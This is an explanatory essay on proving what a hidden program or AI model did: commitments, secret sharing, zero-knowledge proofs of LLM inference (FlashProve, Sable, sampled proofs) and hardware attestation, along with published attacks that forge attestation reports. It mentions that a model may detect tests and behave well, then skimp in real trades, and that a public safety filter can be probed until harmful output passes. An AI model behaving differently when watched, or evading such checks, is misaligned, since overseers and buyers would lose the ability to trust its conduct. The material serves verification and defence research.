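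Suppose the buyer reports 4. The seller must prove that its price is at least 5, which is 0101 in binary. A four-bit number is at least 5 exactly when its first or second bit is 1 and its first, third or fourth bit is also 1. Commitments to a 1 are powers of 3, so for each of these two conditions the seller proves that it knows the exponent for at least one of the relevant commitments. If the price is 0110, the second bit satisfies the first condition and the third bit satisfies the second, but the buyer learns only that the price is from 5 to 15, not which bits satisfied the conditions. The seller does learn the buyer's value, because this protocol protects only the seller's information.

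The method also works for an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the hidden reserve price, whichever is greater. If the bids are 10 and 7 and the reserve is 6, the winner pays 7. The seller proves that the reserve is no higher than 7 without revealing it.

### Proving that a hidden rule is incentive compatible

A single fixed price is always incentive compatible, so buyers need no proof that it is. More complicated rules can give buyers a reason to lie. Canetti and colleagues describe a seller that sets one hidden price for a half chance at an item and another for the remaining half chance. Under this rule, the buyer purchases each half chance whose price is at most half the value they report, but never the second without the first.

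Suppose the prices are 5 and 2, and the buyer's value is 8. Half of 8 is less than 5, so an honest buyer gets nothing. A buyer that claims a value of 10 gets the item for certain, pays 7 and gains 1. If the prices are 2 and 5 instead, an honest buyer pays 2 for a half chance worth 4 and gains 2, more than the 1 it would gain by claiming 10. In general, the rule is incentive compatible exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove this before the buyer reports anything, by comparing the committed bits of the two prices. If the buyer then gets the item for certain, the seller proves that the prices add up to 7 without revealing either.

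Canetti and colleagues prove that a seller can do the same with any selling rule and any property that has a proof of reasonable length. Their general protocol needs only one message from each buyer, its report, and relies on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Its guarantees allow a small probability of failure, ε. If two rules have the same proven properties and give the same outcome, a buyer with realistic computing power has at most a 1/2 + ε chance of identifying which one the seller used. Honest agents can make ε tiny with little extra work, and the pricing examples are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

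The same technique can hide a contract's terms. An employer could commit to paying a worker a fixed share of net revenue and prove that the contract makes effort worthwhile, without revealing the share. Canetti and colleagues mention that this would let an employer hire several workers who could not compare terms, so the secrecy may disadvantage the workers.

Some problems require more than a proof. A buyer with hidden offers from two sellers cannot choose between them just by knowing that both are incentive compatible. A seller cannot prove that a rule respects the spirit of a law if nobody can state that spirit precisely. A failed check exposes a seller that departs from its rule, but it does not force the seller to hand over the item, so someone still has to punish the breach.

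### Computing together without a mediator

Agents that each hold private information can use secure multi-party computation to compute a joint result from it. All of them learn the result, but nothing about the others' inputs beyond what the result reveals. Canetti and colleagues cite an auction in Denmark of allowances for growing sugar beet as a real application.

Many such protocols rely on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. To split a secret among several agents so that any two can recover it, the owner picks a random line whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each agent the line's height at a different nonzero point. Two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. To require three agents, the owner uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and so on.

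Suppose three firms with private costs of 6, 3 and 1 want to know only the total. They work with remainders after division by 11 and choose lines with slopes of 4, 2 and 8.

| Private cost | Share for firm 1 | Share for firm 2 | Share for firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum of shares | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Each firm adds the shares it holds and announces the sum. The announced numbers 2, 5 and 8 lie on a line that rises by 3 at each step, so its value at zero is −1, which equals 10 in this arithmetic. The total cost is therefore 10, and no firm has revealed its own. Multiplying shared values takes extra messages, but with addition and multiplication the firms can carry out any computation one step at a time. The secrecy depends on the firms not colluding, because any two could pool the shares they received from the third and recover its cost.

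### Why agents may withhold the last share

At the end of such a computation, the agents hold shares of the result and have to combine them. Cryptographers traditionally assumed that some agents would honestly follow the protocol. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what happens if every agent wants to learn the secret and also prefers that few others learn it.

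*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem with heirs who each hold a share of the location of a hidden pot of gold. Suppose three heirs must send their shares to one another simultaneously, and all three shares are needed to find the gold. If the other two send their shares, an heir learns the location even without sending one. If either of them withholds, that heir gains nothing by sending one. Sending a share can only help the others, so every heir withholds and nobody finds the gold.

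If there are more shares than necessary to reconstruct the secret, everyone sending their share is technically an equilibrium, since one missing share changes nothing. Halpern and Teague discard this equilibrium because sending a share never helps the sender and sometimes hurts it.

More rounds of messages do not help if everyone knows when the exchange must end. Nobody gains by sending a share in the last round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove that under their assumptions no protocol with a known time limit works, including protocols for the fair exchange of two secrets.

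Their solution makes agents unsure which round matters. Each of three agents flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. They exchange masked bits to find out whether the number of heads is odd, without learning how any other agent's coin landed. An agent sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin landed heads. If there are three heads, all three agents send their shares. If there is one head, one agent sends a share that is useless alone, and otherwise nobody sends. After an unsuccessful attempt, they start again with fresh shares, but if an expected share is missing, they stop for good.

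Suppose an agent gets 3 if it alone learns the secret, 2 if everyone does and 1 if nobody does. With α = 1/3, an agent that is supposed to send its share assigns probability 1/5 to the other two also sending theirs. Withholding therefore earns it 3 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5 = 1.4 on average, less than the 2 it gets by following the protocol. The protocol is slow, taking an average of 27 attempts with five rounds each. The designer must also know enough about the agents' payoffs to choose α, and messages must arrive on time.

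Halpern and Teague believed that two agents could not share a secret in this way. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) presents a method that works for two. In each round, the agents use a joint computation to produce new shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise. The agents cannot tell which until they combine the shares, so an agent that withholds its share will probably end the exchange without learning the secret. With the payoffs above, any α up to 1/2 removes the incentive to withhold. The original owner has to distribute shares only once.

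### When an agent can quit early

These methods work because an agent that quits risks losing something it wants. If it can quit and still get a result it likes, complete fairness may be impossible.

For example, two agents may want to toss a coin to choose between plans that favour different sides. The first agent commits to a random bit, the second announces a random bit, and the first then opens its commitment. The coin is heads if the bits match. But the first agent knows the result before opening its commitment, and can refuse to open it if it dislikes the result. If the second agent tosses its own coin whenever this happens, the first gets its preferred result three-quarters of the time overall.

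Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that no protocol between two agents can remove this advantage entirely. At any point, each agent has a fallback result that it would use if the other stopped. The two fallbacks are independent before any messages are sent but must agree at the end, so some messages must make them more likely to agree. An agent can look at its own fallback before deciding whether to send the next message. If honest agents always agree after r rounds, some quitting strategy shifts the other agent's probability of getting a particular result by at least 1/(8r + 2). For 100 rounds, this is about 0.12 percentage points.

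Repeating the simple coin toss many times and taking the majority reduces the advantage of quitting, because quitting can affect only one toss. In Cleve's version, the advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Agents can therefore make the result fairer by exchanging more messages, but they cannot make it perfectly fair.

The limit also applies to larger groups if half the members may cheat, because two agents could each simulate one half. Chung, Guo and colleagues point out in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that it holds for a corrupt majority even if the cheaters have limited computing power and only cheat by stopping early. A group can avoid the limit if most members are honest or if quitting carries a penalty.

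### When agents can replace a mediator

A trusted mediator can collect private information and send each agent a result or a recommendation. Whether the agents can do without one depends on how many of them may collude. For a group of n agents in which up to k may collude, Abraham and colleagues proved the following about computing a function together:

- If 3k < n, the agents need neither cryptography nor knowledge of one another's payoffs, and the protocol takes two runs of the computation on average.
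- If 2k < n, it is just as fast, but the designer must know enough about their payoffs to set the protocol's security level.
- If k < n, the agents also need cryptography, and deviating may gain them a small amount. The average number of runs grows as the chance α of a real round shrinks.

These results assume that the agents prefer learning the result to not learning it. But some agents may behave in ways that their expected payoffs do not explain, because they are malicious, faulty or want something else. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) allows for up to t such agents in addition to the k who may collude. It also considers games in general, where stopping the computation may not deter anyone. The other agents may then need a punishment, a way of acting that leaves everyone worse off than following the mediator would.

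| Size of group | Smallest group if k = 1 and t = 1 | What the agents need |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | 7 | Private channels only |
| n > 2k + 3t | 6 | Known payoffs and a punishment |
| n > 2k + 2t | 5 | A way to broadcast to everyone |
| n > k + 3t | 5 | Cryptography |
| n > k + t | 3 | Cryptography and a trusted directory of signature keys |

In the last three cases, the result is approximate, so an agent may still gain a little by deviating. Abraham and colleagues show that these bounds are tight in general, because for groups below each threshold there are games in which the agents cannot replace the mediator on the same terms. They acknowledge that the agents must still trust something, such as the key directory, but suggest that this may be easier to trust and work with than a mediator.

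These protocols replace a mediator that gives advice, which agents can ignore. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would still defect after any joint computation. A mediator that makes the players' moves for them could change this, but exchanging messages cannot replace such a mediator because each player still controls their own move.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof can establish that a result follows from the inputs, but an agent may enter false inputs. Halpern and Teague give the example of agents who each hold a private bit and want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. If one agent reports the opposite of its true bit, everyone else gets the wrong answer, while the liar can reverse that answer to get the right one. Abraham and colleagues point out that even a trusted mediator could not solve this.

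For the same reason, a joint computation does not remove the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit on bargaining. It could compare a buyer's bid with a seller's ask and reveal only what is necessary, but both agents could still misstate their values. A document signed by someone who knows those values would help, though the other agents would then have to trust the signer.

*DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to divide rewards among LLM agents that trade cryptocurrency together. The system pays each agent its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined the team. The proof shows that the payments follow from recorded values for every possible team, and checking it takes about the same amount of computation however many agents there are.

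But the proof takes those recorded values as given. Suppose agents A and B would each earn 2 alone and a total of 6 together. The correct division is 3 each. If the evaluation wrongly records that A would earn 4 alone, A gets 4 and B gets 2, and the proof is still valid.

Proofs about services have a similar limit. Suppose the service in the running example is to run an agreed program on a million records the buyer has supplied. The seller can prove that its output is what the program produces from those records, and it cannot produce a valid proof if it skips some of the work. When payment depends on the proof, skimping earns the seller −1 instead of 5, while full service still earns it 2, so it delivers in full.

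The proof alone does not make payment conditional, so whoever moves first still has to trust the other. The agents also need something that holds the money until the proof arrives. At this price, producing the proof must cost the seller less than 2, which is a serious obstacle if the service is running a large AI model.

Now suppose the service is cleaning a warehouse. The seller can prove that an agreed program examined a photograph and classified the floor as clean. The proof does not establish that the photograph shows the right warehouse or was taken today. A skimper can submit an old photograph as easily as a reliable seller can submit a new one. If the buyer thought that half of all sellers were reliable, the proof gives it no reason to change that estimate, and the buyer still does not pay.

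An agent can also run a second program elsewhere. In the auction with bids of 10 and 7 and a hidden reserve of 6, the seller can prove that it applied its rule correctly and that the winner owes 7. If the seller also runs a program that bids 9 under another name, the winner owes 9, and every proof is still valid. To rule this out, the seller would have to prove that it controls none of the bidders, but the computation contains no information about who controls them.

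## Proving which AI model ran

Suppose the service in the running example is answering questions with a large AI model. The seller has promised a particular model and particular instructions, but could use something cheaper. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common ways to do this: substituting a smaller model, rounding the model's numbers to fewer digits, skipping part of the computation, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, changing the hidden instructions, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. The buyer sees only the text, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that even a good answer is unreliable evidence of which model produced it.

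### Turning an answer into a statement

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the list by large tables of fixed numbers, called weights. Between multiplications it applies non-linear functions such as exponentials. The last layer scores every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

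Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to prove as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the answer, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that decides between likely tokens. The provider must not choose the seed itself. A typical proof has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once for all answers.
2. It runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to the record.
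3. It proves that each recorded matrix product follows from its inputs and the committed weights.
4. It proves the same for each non-linear step.

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the layers form a chain from the prompt to the answer. *NANOZK* uses this structure to prove each layer's computation separately.

A checker can test a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose the weights turn a pair of numbers (a, b) into (2a + b, 3b), and the provider claims that the tokens (1, 2) and (4, 0) became (4, 6) and (8, 0). The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and adds 3 times the first token to 5 times the second, which gives (23, 6). Applying the weights to this combined token gives (52, 18). Combining the claimed outputs in the same way also gives (52, 18), so they pass the check. If the provider had claimed 7 instead of 8, the outputs would have combined to (47,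 18), and the mismatch would have exposed the error.

Even with thousands of tokens, the checker applies the weights only once. A false output almost never passes if the random numbers come from a large range and the provider must commit to its outputs before seeing them. Sable uses the more elaborate sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about whole matrices to a few values that the checker can compare with the commitments.

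For the non-linear steps, Sable uses a fixed table of permitted input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair in its record appears in the table. Processing 16,384 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, takes about 700 billion of these table lookups.

These methods need exact whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down both times. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up. The order of additions depends on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores. If the difference changes which token the model picks, the rest of the output can change too.

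Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer version that fixes how each result is rounded, and the seller must serve that version. The integer version's top-scoring token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. Integer versions of two newer models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Sable computes with remainders, like the examples in the previous section. With a divisor of 11, a provider could record 2 where the true value was 13, because both leave a remainder of 2. Sable's proofs therefore limit the size of each value, which keeps both sides of every equation below Sable's divisor of about 2.1 billion.

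### What a full proof costs

A 2024 system called zkLLM could prove that an answer came from a particular model with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues put its proving time at around 15 minutes and wrote that full proofs for machine-learning models still appeared infeasible.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick. Sable appeared the same month. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier system had proved output from this model, and that it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

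| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Proving time | 803 s | 221–226 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Song reports nearly the same range, 71 to 93 times. The baseline is eight H100s processing a finished text in one pass, which takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer model takes to compute the same tokens. Because the baselines differ,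 these ratios don't show which system needs less compute.

FlashProve's speed also depends on handling many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 but only 17 for a single request, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute on its own. Solberg points out that, by default, the proof covers only one new token, the top-scoring one after those 1,024. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check random choices between tokens, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

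Checking a FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads. The developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, but Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

Sable's proofs cover whole replies, including the random choices and the stopping point. Solberg calculates that they are 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM's, though newer hardware may explain part of this. At public GPU prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, FlashProve is still 6 to 11 times faster than Sable per parameter used.

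Even these costs would prevent the trade in the running example. If the seller's whole cost of 4 comes from running the model, a proof at 41 times that cost would add 164, which is more than the trade's gain of 6.

The seller could instead prove a random selection of its answers, as long as it commits to its record of each answer before learning which ones it must prove. A proof costs 200, which is 50 times the cost of running the model, so proving one answer in 200 adds an average of 1 per answer. But a seller that skimped would save 3 on each answer, or 600 over 200 answers, and would also avoid paying 200 for a proof. To deter skimping, the penalty for failing to produce a valid proof would have to exceed 800.

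### Proving a random sample of the work

A provider can also prove only part of the work behind each answer. In FlashProve-Next, by an independent researcher, the provider runs the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, records the intermediate values and commits to them. It then proves that a random sample of pieces of the computation is correct. The proof recalculates each sampled piece from its own recorded inputs, so small differences do not build up from layer to layer, and it allows only for rounding.

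If a share s of the work is bad and the proof checks k random pieces, the bad work goes undetected with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. For s = 0.5 and k = 20, this is about one in a million.

That would be enough if the provider had only one attempt, but it can make many. To avoid waiting for the buyer's challenge, the provider computes the sample from its own commitment with a public function. If the sample would expose bad work, the provider can change a random number in the commitment and get a new sample. It can expect to find a sample with only good pieces after about a million attempts. Song reports that finding a favourable sample takes 12.5 milliseconds in another system, which samples three internal pieces.

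Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the service's lifetime and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Each attempt must then have less than a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance of success. When half the work is bad, each sample halves the chance of escaping detection, so the proof needs slightly more than 100 samples.

FlashProve-Next uses 105 samples for each of three groups: processing the prompt, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. Without separate groups, a provider could process a 10,000-token prompt correctly and use a cheaper model for a 500-token answer, so that only about 5% of the total work would be bad. Retrying is harder if an outside source picks the samples after the provider has committed. In that case, Song uses 153 samples in all, with a weaker target of about one in a million.

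Smaller amounts of bad work are harder to catch. If a tenth of the work in a group is bad, 105 samples all miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider that can retry will soon succeed. A sampled proof therefore needs a threshold for the share of bad work, below which it guarantees nothing. Song's default is one half, so the guarantee does not cover a provider that skips 49% of the work on every answer. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

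Song considers a threshold of one half acceptable because most practical ways to cheat affect much more of the work. For example, switching an answer to a cheaper model makes every piece of that answer bad. A provider that mixes two models to stay below the threshold must keep both loaded and saves less than half the cost. In the running example, the skimper saves three-quarters of its cost, which would normally put it above the threshold. But a seller could save almost 2 of its cost of 4 by skipping just under half the work.

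There are exceptions. A provider could replace the prompt's intermediate values with zeros partway through the model, which Song estimates would save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counted as bad. FlashProve-Next does not guard against this, because Song considers it too unusual to be worth preventing.

The commitment covers the hidden instructions as well as the weights, so a proof can show that the provider used the promised instructions without revealing them. In a test with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the checker accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, which included using coarser weights, skipping layers, shortening the prompt and changing the instructions.

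Such proofs are still slow, even with sampling. With 153 samples, proving an answer from this model took 570 seconds on a workstation with an RTX 6000D GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore also suggests proving at most 1% of answers.

### A lighter check

In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then shows the client a few of them, without cryptographically proving any part of the computation. The commitment uses a Merkle tree, which is built with a hash function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The provider hashes the values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. To show that a value was among a million committed ones, the provider sends the value and about 20 fingerprints.

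The client picks a random value in the model's output and asks for the values in the previous layer that fed into it. It combines these values using the correct weights and checks that the result matches. It then picks one of the earlier values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. Checking unconnected values throughout the model would work less well, because the records of different models often differ only in the later layers.

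This reduces the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds on ordinary hardware, but the check reveals intermediate values and weights, so it does not keep the model secret. It also detects only models that behave very differently from the promised one, and its security rests on experiments instead of a proof that covers every way of cheating. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every such substitution. The researchers also tried several ways to forge a record that would pass, and all of them failed.

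A buyer who does more of the work can avoid both the weaknesses of sampling and the computation needed for a full proof. In *Maverick* (2026), a method unrelated to the Llama model of that name, the buyer checks the matrix products while the server generates the answer, and the server does no extra work. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the buyer needs to store only 3.3 GB.

Agents can also settle disputes by rerunning the computation, or rely on hardware attestation, which takes far less compute than a full proof but requires them to trust the chip's maker.

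### Identity and conduct

A proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but the buyer still needs to know which model those weights belong to. For a public model, anyone can calculate a commitment like Sable's from the published weights. For a secret model, the buyer may have to trust the provider. Song cites an attack in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so that a model that looks large costs little to run. The proof is still valid because the answers come from the committed weights.

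An independent evaluator can solve this problem by testing a model and publishing the results together with the model's commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this use. A buyer could then check that the model now running is the one the evaluator tested, not a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

Suppose an AI seller provides full service 90% of the time in tests. A buyer that knows it is dealing with this model expects to gain 10 × 0.9 − 6 = 3. If the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the provider has substituted a model that always skimps, the probability of full service falls to 45% and the buyer expects to lose 1.5, so it does not pay. Proof that the tested model is running would make the buyer willing to pay again. But if the model had provided full service only half of the time in tests, the buyer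 would refuse even with a perfect proof.

Knowing which program ran is enough to predict the behaviour of a simple one such as CliqueBot, which cooperates with exact copies of itself, because its few lines of code show everything it will do. Reading all of a large model's weights does not show what it will do. The same model with the same instructions may cooperate in one conversation and defect in another. It may also detect a test and behave well in it, then skimp in a real trade, even though the proofs correctly identify the model both times.

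## Hardware attestation and its limits

A buyer can also use the seller's hardware to learn which program the seller ran. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep a program and its data safe from the machine's owner. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report identifying the program in the TEE. To rely on this report, the agents must trust the chip's maker and, as recent attacks have shown, whoever holds the machine.

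Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprints and keys. On servers, Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Cloud companies sell this protection as "confidential computing".

### How remote attestation works

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describe a procedure with five parts:

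1. **Key:** Each chip holds a secret from which it derives a signing key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for this key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. **Measurement:** When a program loads, the TEE computes its hash, which changes if anyone alters a single line.
3. **Report:** The chip signs a report containing the measurement and a field that the program fills in itself, often with a hash of its input and output.
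4. **Comparison:** The buyer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the buyer can calculate this value itself.
5. **Channel:** To receive private data, the program puts a fingerprint of its encryption key or certificate in the report. The buyer then encrypts its data so that only the holder of that key can read it.

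The buyer can rely on the field in the third step because the program's public code shows what the program writes there.

A manufacturer also needs to stop machines with outdated, flawed firmware from passing as updated ones. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain AMD's method, which uses a hash function that is infeasible to reverse. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255. The chip hashes its root secret 245 times to get the value for version 10, and 244 times for version 11. Version 10 can hash its value once more to get version 9's, but it cannot feasibly reverse the hash to get version 11's. Someone who breaks into old firmware therefore cannot sign reports as a newer version unless they find the root secret.

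Attestation also has a weakness in its last step, which ties the report to an encrypted channel. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of making this link. None prevented an attack in which a client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The protocol establishes which software is running but not which machine the client has reached. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

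### Isolation, measurement and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes three guarantees that people often confuse. Suppose a buyer sends confidential records to a seller's machine for processing.

- **Isolation** keeps the seller from reading or changing the records while the program works on them.
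- **Measurement** shows that the program is the agreed one.
- **Custody** concerns who physically holds the machine and whether they protect it from tampering.

Chip makers supply the first two. Standard reports contain no evidence of the third, although the first two depend on it. For example, Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the engineer points out that anyone could run it on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

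### What an agent can promise

Attestation can stop an agent from showing one program and running another. Two players could each run CliqueBot in a TEE. Each copy would then only have to check that the measurement in the other's report matches its own.

The program must also have sole control over the action it is meant to carry out. If a seller's attested program is written to pay a refund from an account, but the seller keeps a copy of the account's key, the seller can empty the account before the program pays. The program therefore has to create the key inside the TEE and never release it.

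Attestation does not force the seller to run the program at all, since the owner of a machine can always switch it off, so payment has to depend on the report, as it does with cryptographic proofs.

False inputs remain a problem too, but a TEE can reduce it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can show that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the website was right. In the warehouse example, the program could fetch the photograph from an independent security company instead of the seller. The buyer would then have to trust that company's camera.

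### Proving that a safety filter ran

Jin and colleagues used attestation to let the developer of an AI agent prove that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, had checked the agent's answers. The filter is public, but the agent's instructions can stay secret. The TEE loads and measures a program containing the filter before it loads the agent. Everything the agent receives or produces must pass through this program. A user who asks for proof gets a signed report covering the filter, the question and the answer.

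In tests with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the user's check detected all 10 attempts to change the filter's code, all 100 changes to the report and all 100 changes to the answer. The tests also measured how much the TEE slowed the agent down.

| Task | In the TEE | Ordinary server | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Answers to general chat messages | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
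| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Answers to factual questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Producing a report took another 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, although this was 18.5 times as much as a typical server for this kind of agent, mainly because the enclave needs more memory. The language models ran elsewhere, so these figures do not include the time and money needed to protect a large model. The report does not prove which model the outside company used.

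If attestation raised the seller's cost in the running example by 25% to 38%, full service would cost the seller between 5 and about 5.5. The seller would still earn between about 0.5 and 1 from the trade, whereas a full proof would cost too much for it to profit.

Jin and colleagues warn that proving a filter ran does not establish that the system is safe. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also experiment until they find harmful answers that get through.

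Suppose half of all sellers skimp, and a public filter stops 54% of skimped work until the seller does it properly. The chance of full service rises from 50% to 77%, so the buyer pays, expecting to gain 1.7. If skimpers learn to fool the filter every time, the chance falls back to 50% and the buyer expects to lose 1, even though the attestation report is just as valid as before.

### Certifying a secret program

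A buyer cannot calculate the expected measurement of a program that the seller keeps secret. If the seller supplies the value, a match shows only that the machine is running whatever program has that hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a way to prove something about such a program without revealing it:

1. A public building tool, running in a TEE, compiles the secret source code. Its report links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program.
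2. A public auditing tool, also in a TEE, tests the same source code. Its report links the hash of the source code to the test results.
3. The seller runs the finished program. The buyer checks that its measurement matches the first report, and that both reports contain the same source code hash.

The audit could be a scan for security flaws, a review by an AI model or a check of a formal proof. It could also run a benchmark on a secret AI model and link the score to the hash of the model's weights.

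Imamura built a small version that runs inside Intel's SGX, where it checks the syntax of a Python script and scans the script for security problems. This demonstrates the second step, but Imamura gives no measurements of the time it adds.

A seller can run many audits and show only the best result. For example, if a flawed program has a one in ten chance of passing a randomised test, a seller that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of passing at least once. Imamura therefore recommends that buyers specify which audits they require. For a randomised test, the buyer would also have to choose the random seed or limit the number of attempts.

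### Forged reports

All these guarantees fail if someone can forge a report. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues announced in *TEE.fail* that they had recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had estimated that such attacks cost about $170,000. With a recovered key, an attacker can sign a report that names any program, even for a computer with no protection. The researchers also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's AI chips while running the workload unprotected.

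The weakness arose because Intel adopted a simpler form of memory encryption, with fewer safeguards, so that SGX could protect up to 1 TB of memory on servers. SGX on personal computers could protect up to 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update cannot fix the weakness in existing chips.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position. But many customers used TEEs because they did not want to trust the machine's operator.

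Physical attacks have since become cheaper. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used a device built from $159 in parts to make an Intel server issue a valid report with a false measurement. The attacker must also control the server's software, but needs only brief access to the hardware (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

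Other attacks need no physical access. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. An attacker with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version, which defeats the chain of hashes described above. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

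XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, tested on a newer AMD processor, that made a malicious virtual machine produce reports describing a harmless one. AMD does treat this flaw as its responsibility. AMD planned to send server makers a fix in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

Whether forgery is profitable depends on how much the attacker can gain. If the payoffs in the running example were in dollars, skimping would save the seller $3 per trade. Ignoring the attacker's time, equipment costing $1,000 would pay for itself after 334 trades, and parts costing $159 would do so after 53 trades.

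Attestation can be useful even when some sellers can forge reports. Suppose half of all sellers would skimp if they could, and the buyer pays only for a report from a program that provides full service. Skimpers that cannot forge a report will run the real program, because they earn 2 from the trade and nothing without it. If a share f of the skimpers can forge one, the chance of full service is 1 − f/2. The buyer needs this chance to be at least 60%, so it will pay as long as no more than 80% of skimpers can forge reports. But a successful attack often works on every chip of the same design, so f can rise suddenly once the attack becomes public.

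### Proving who holds the machine

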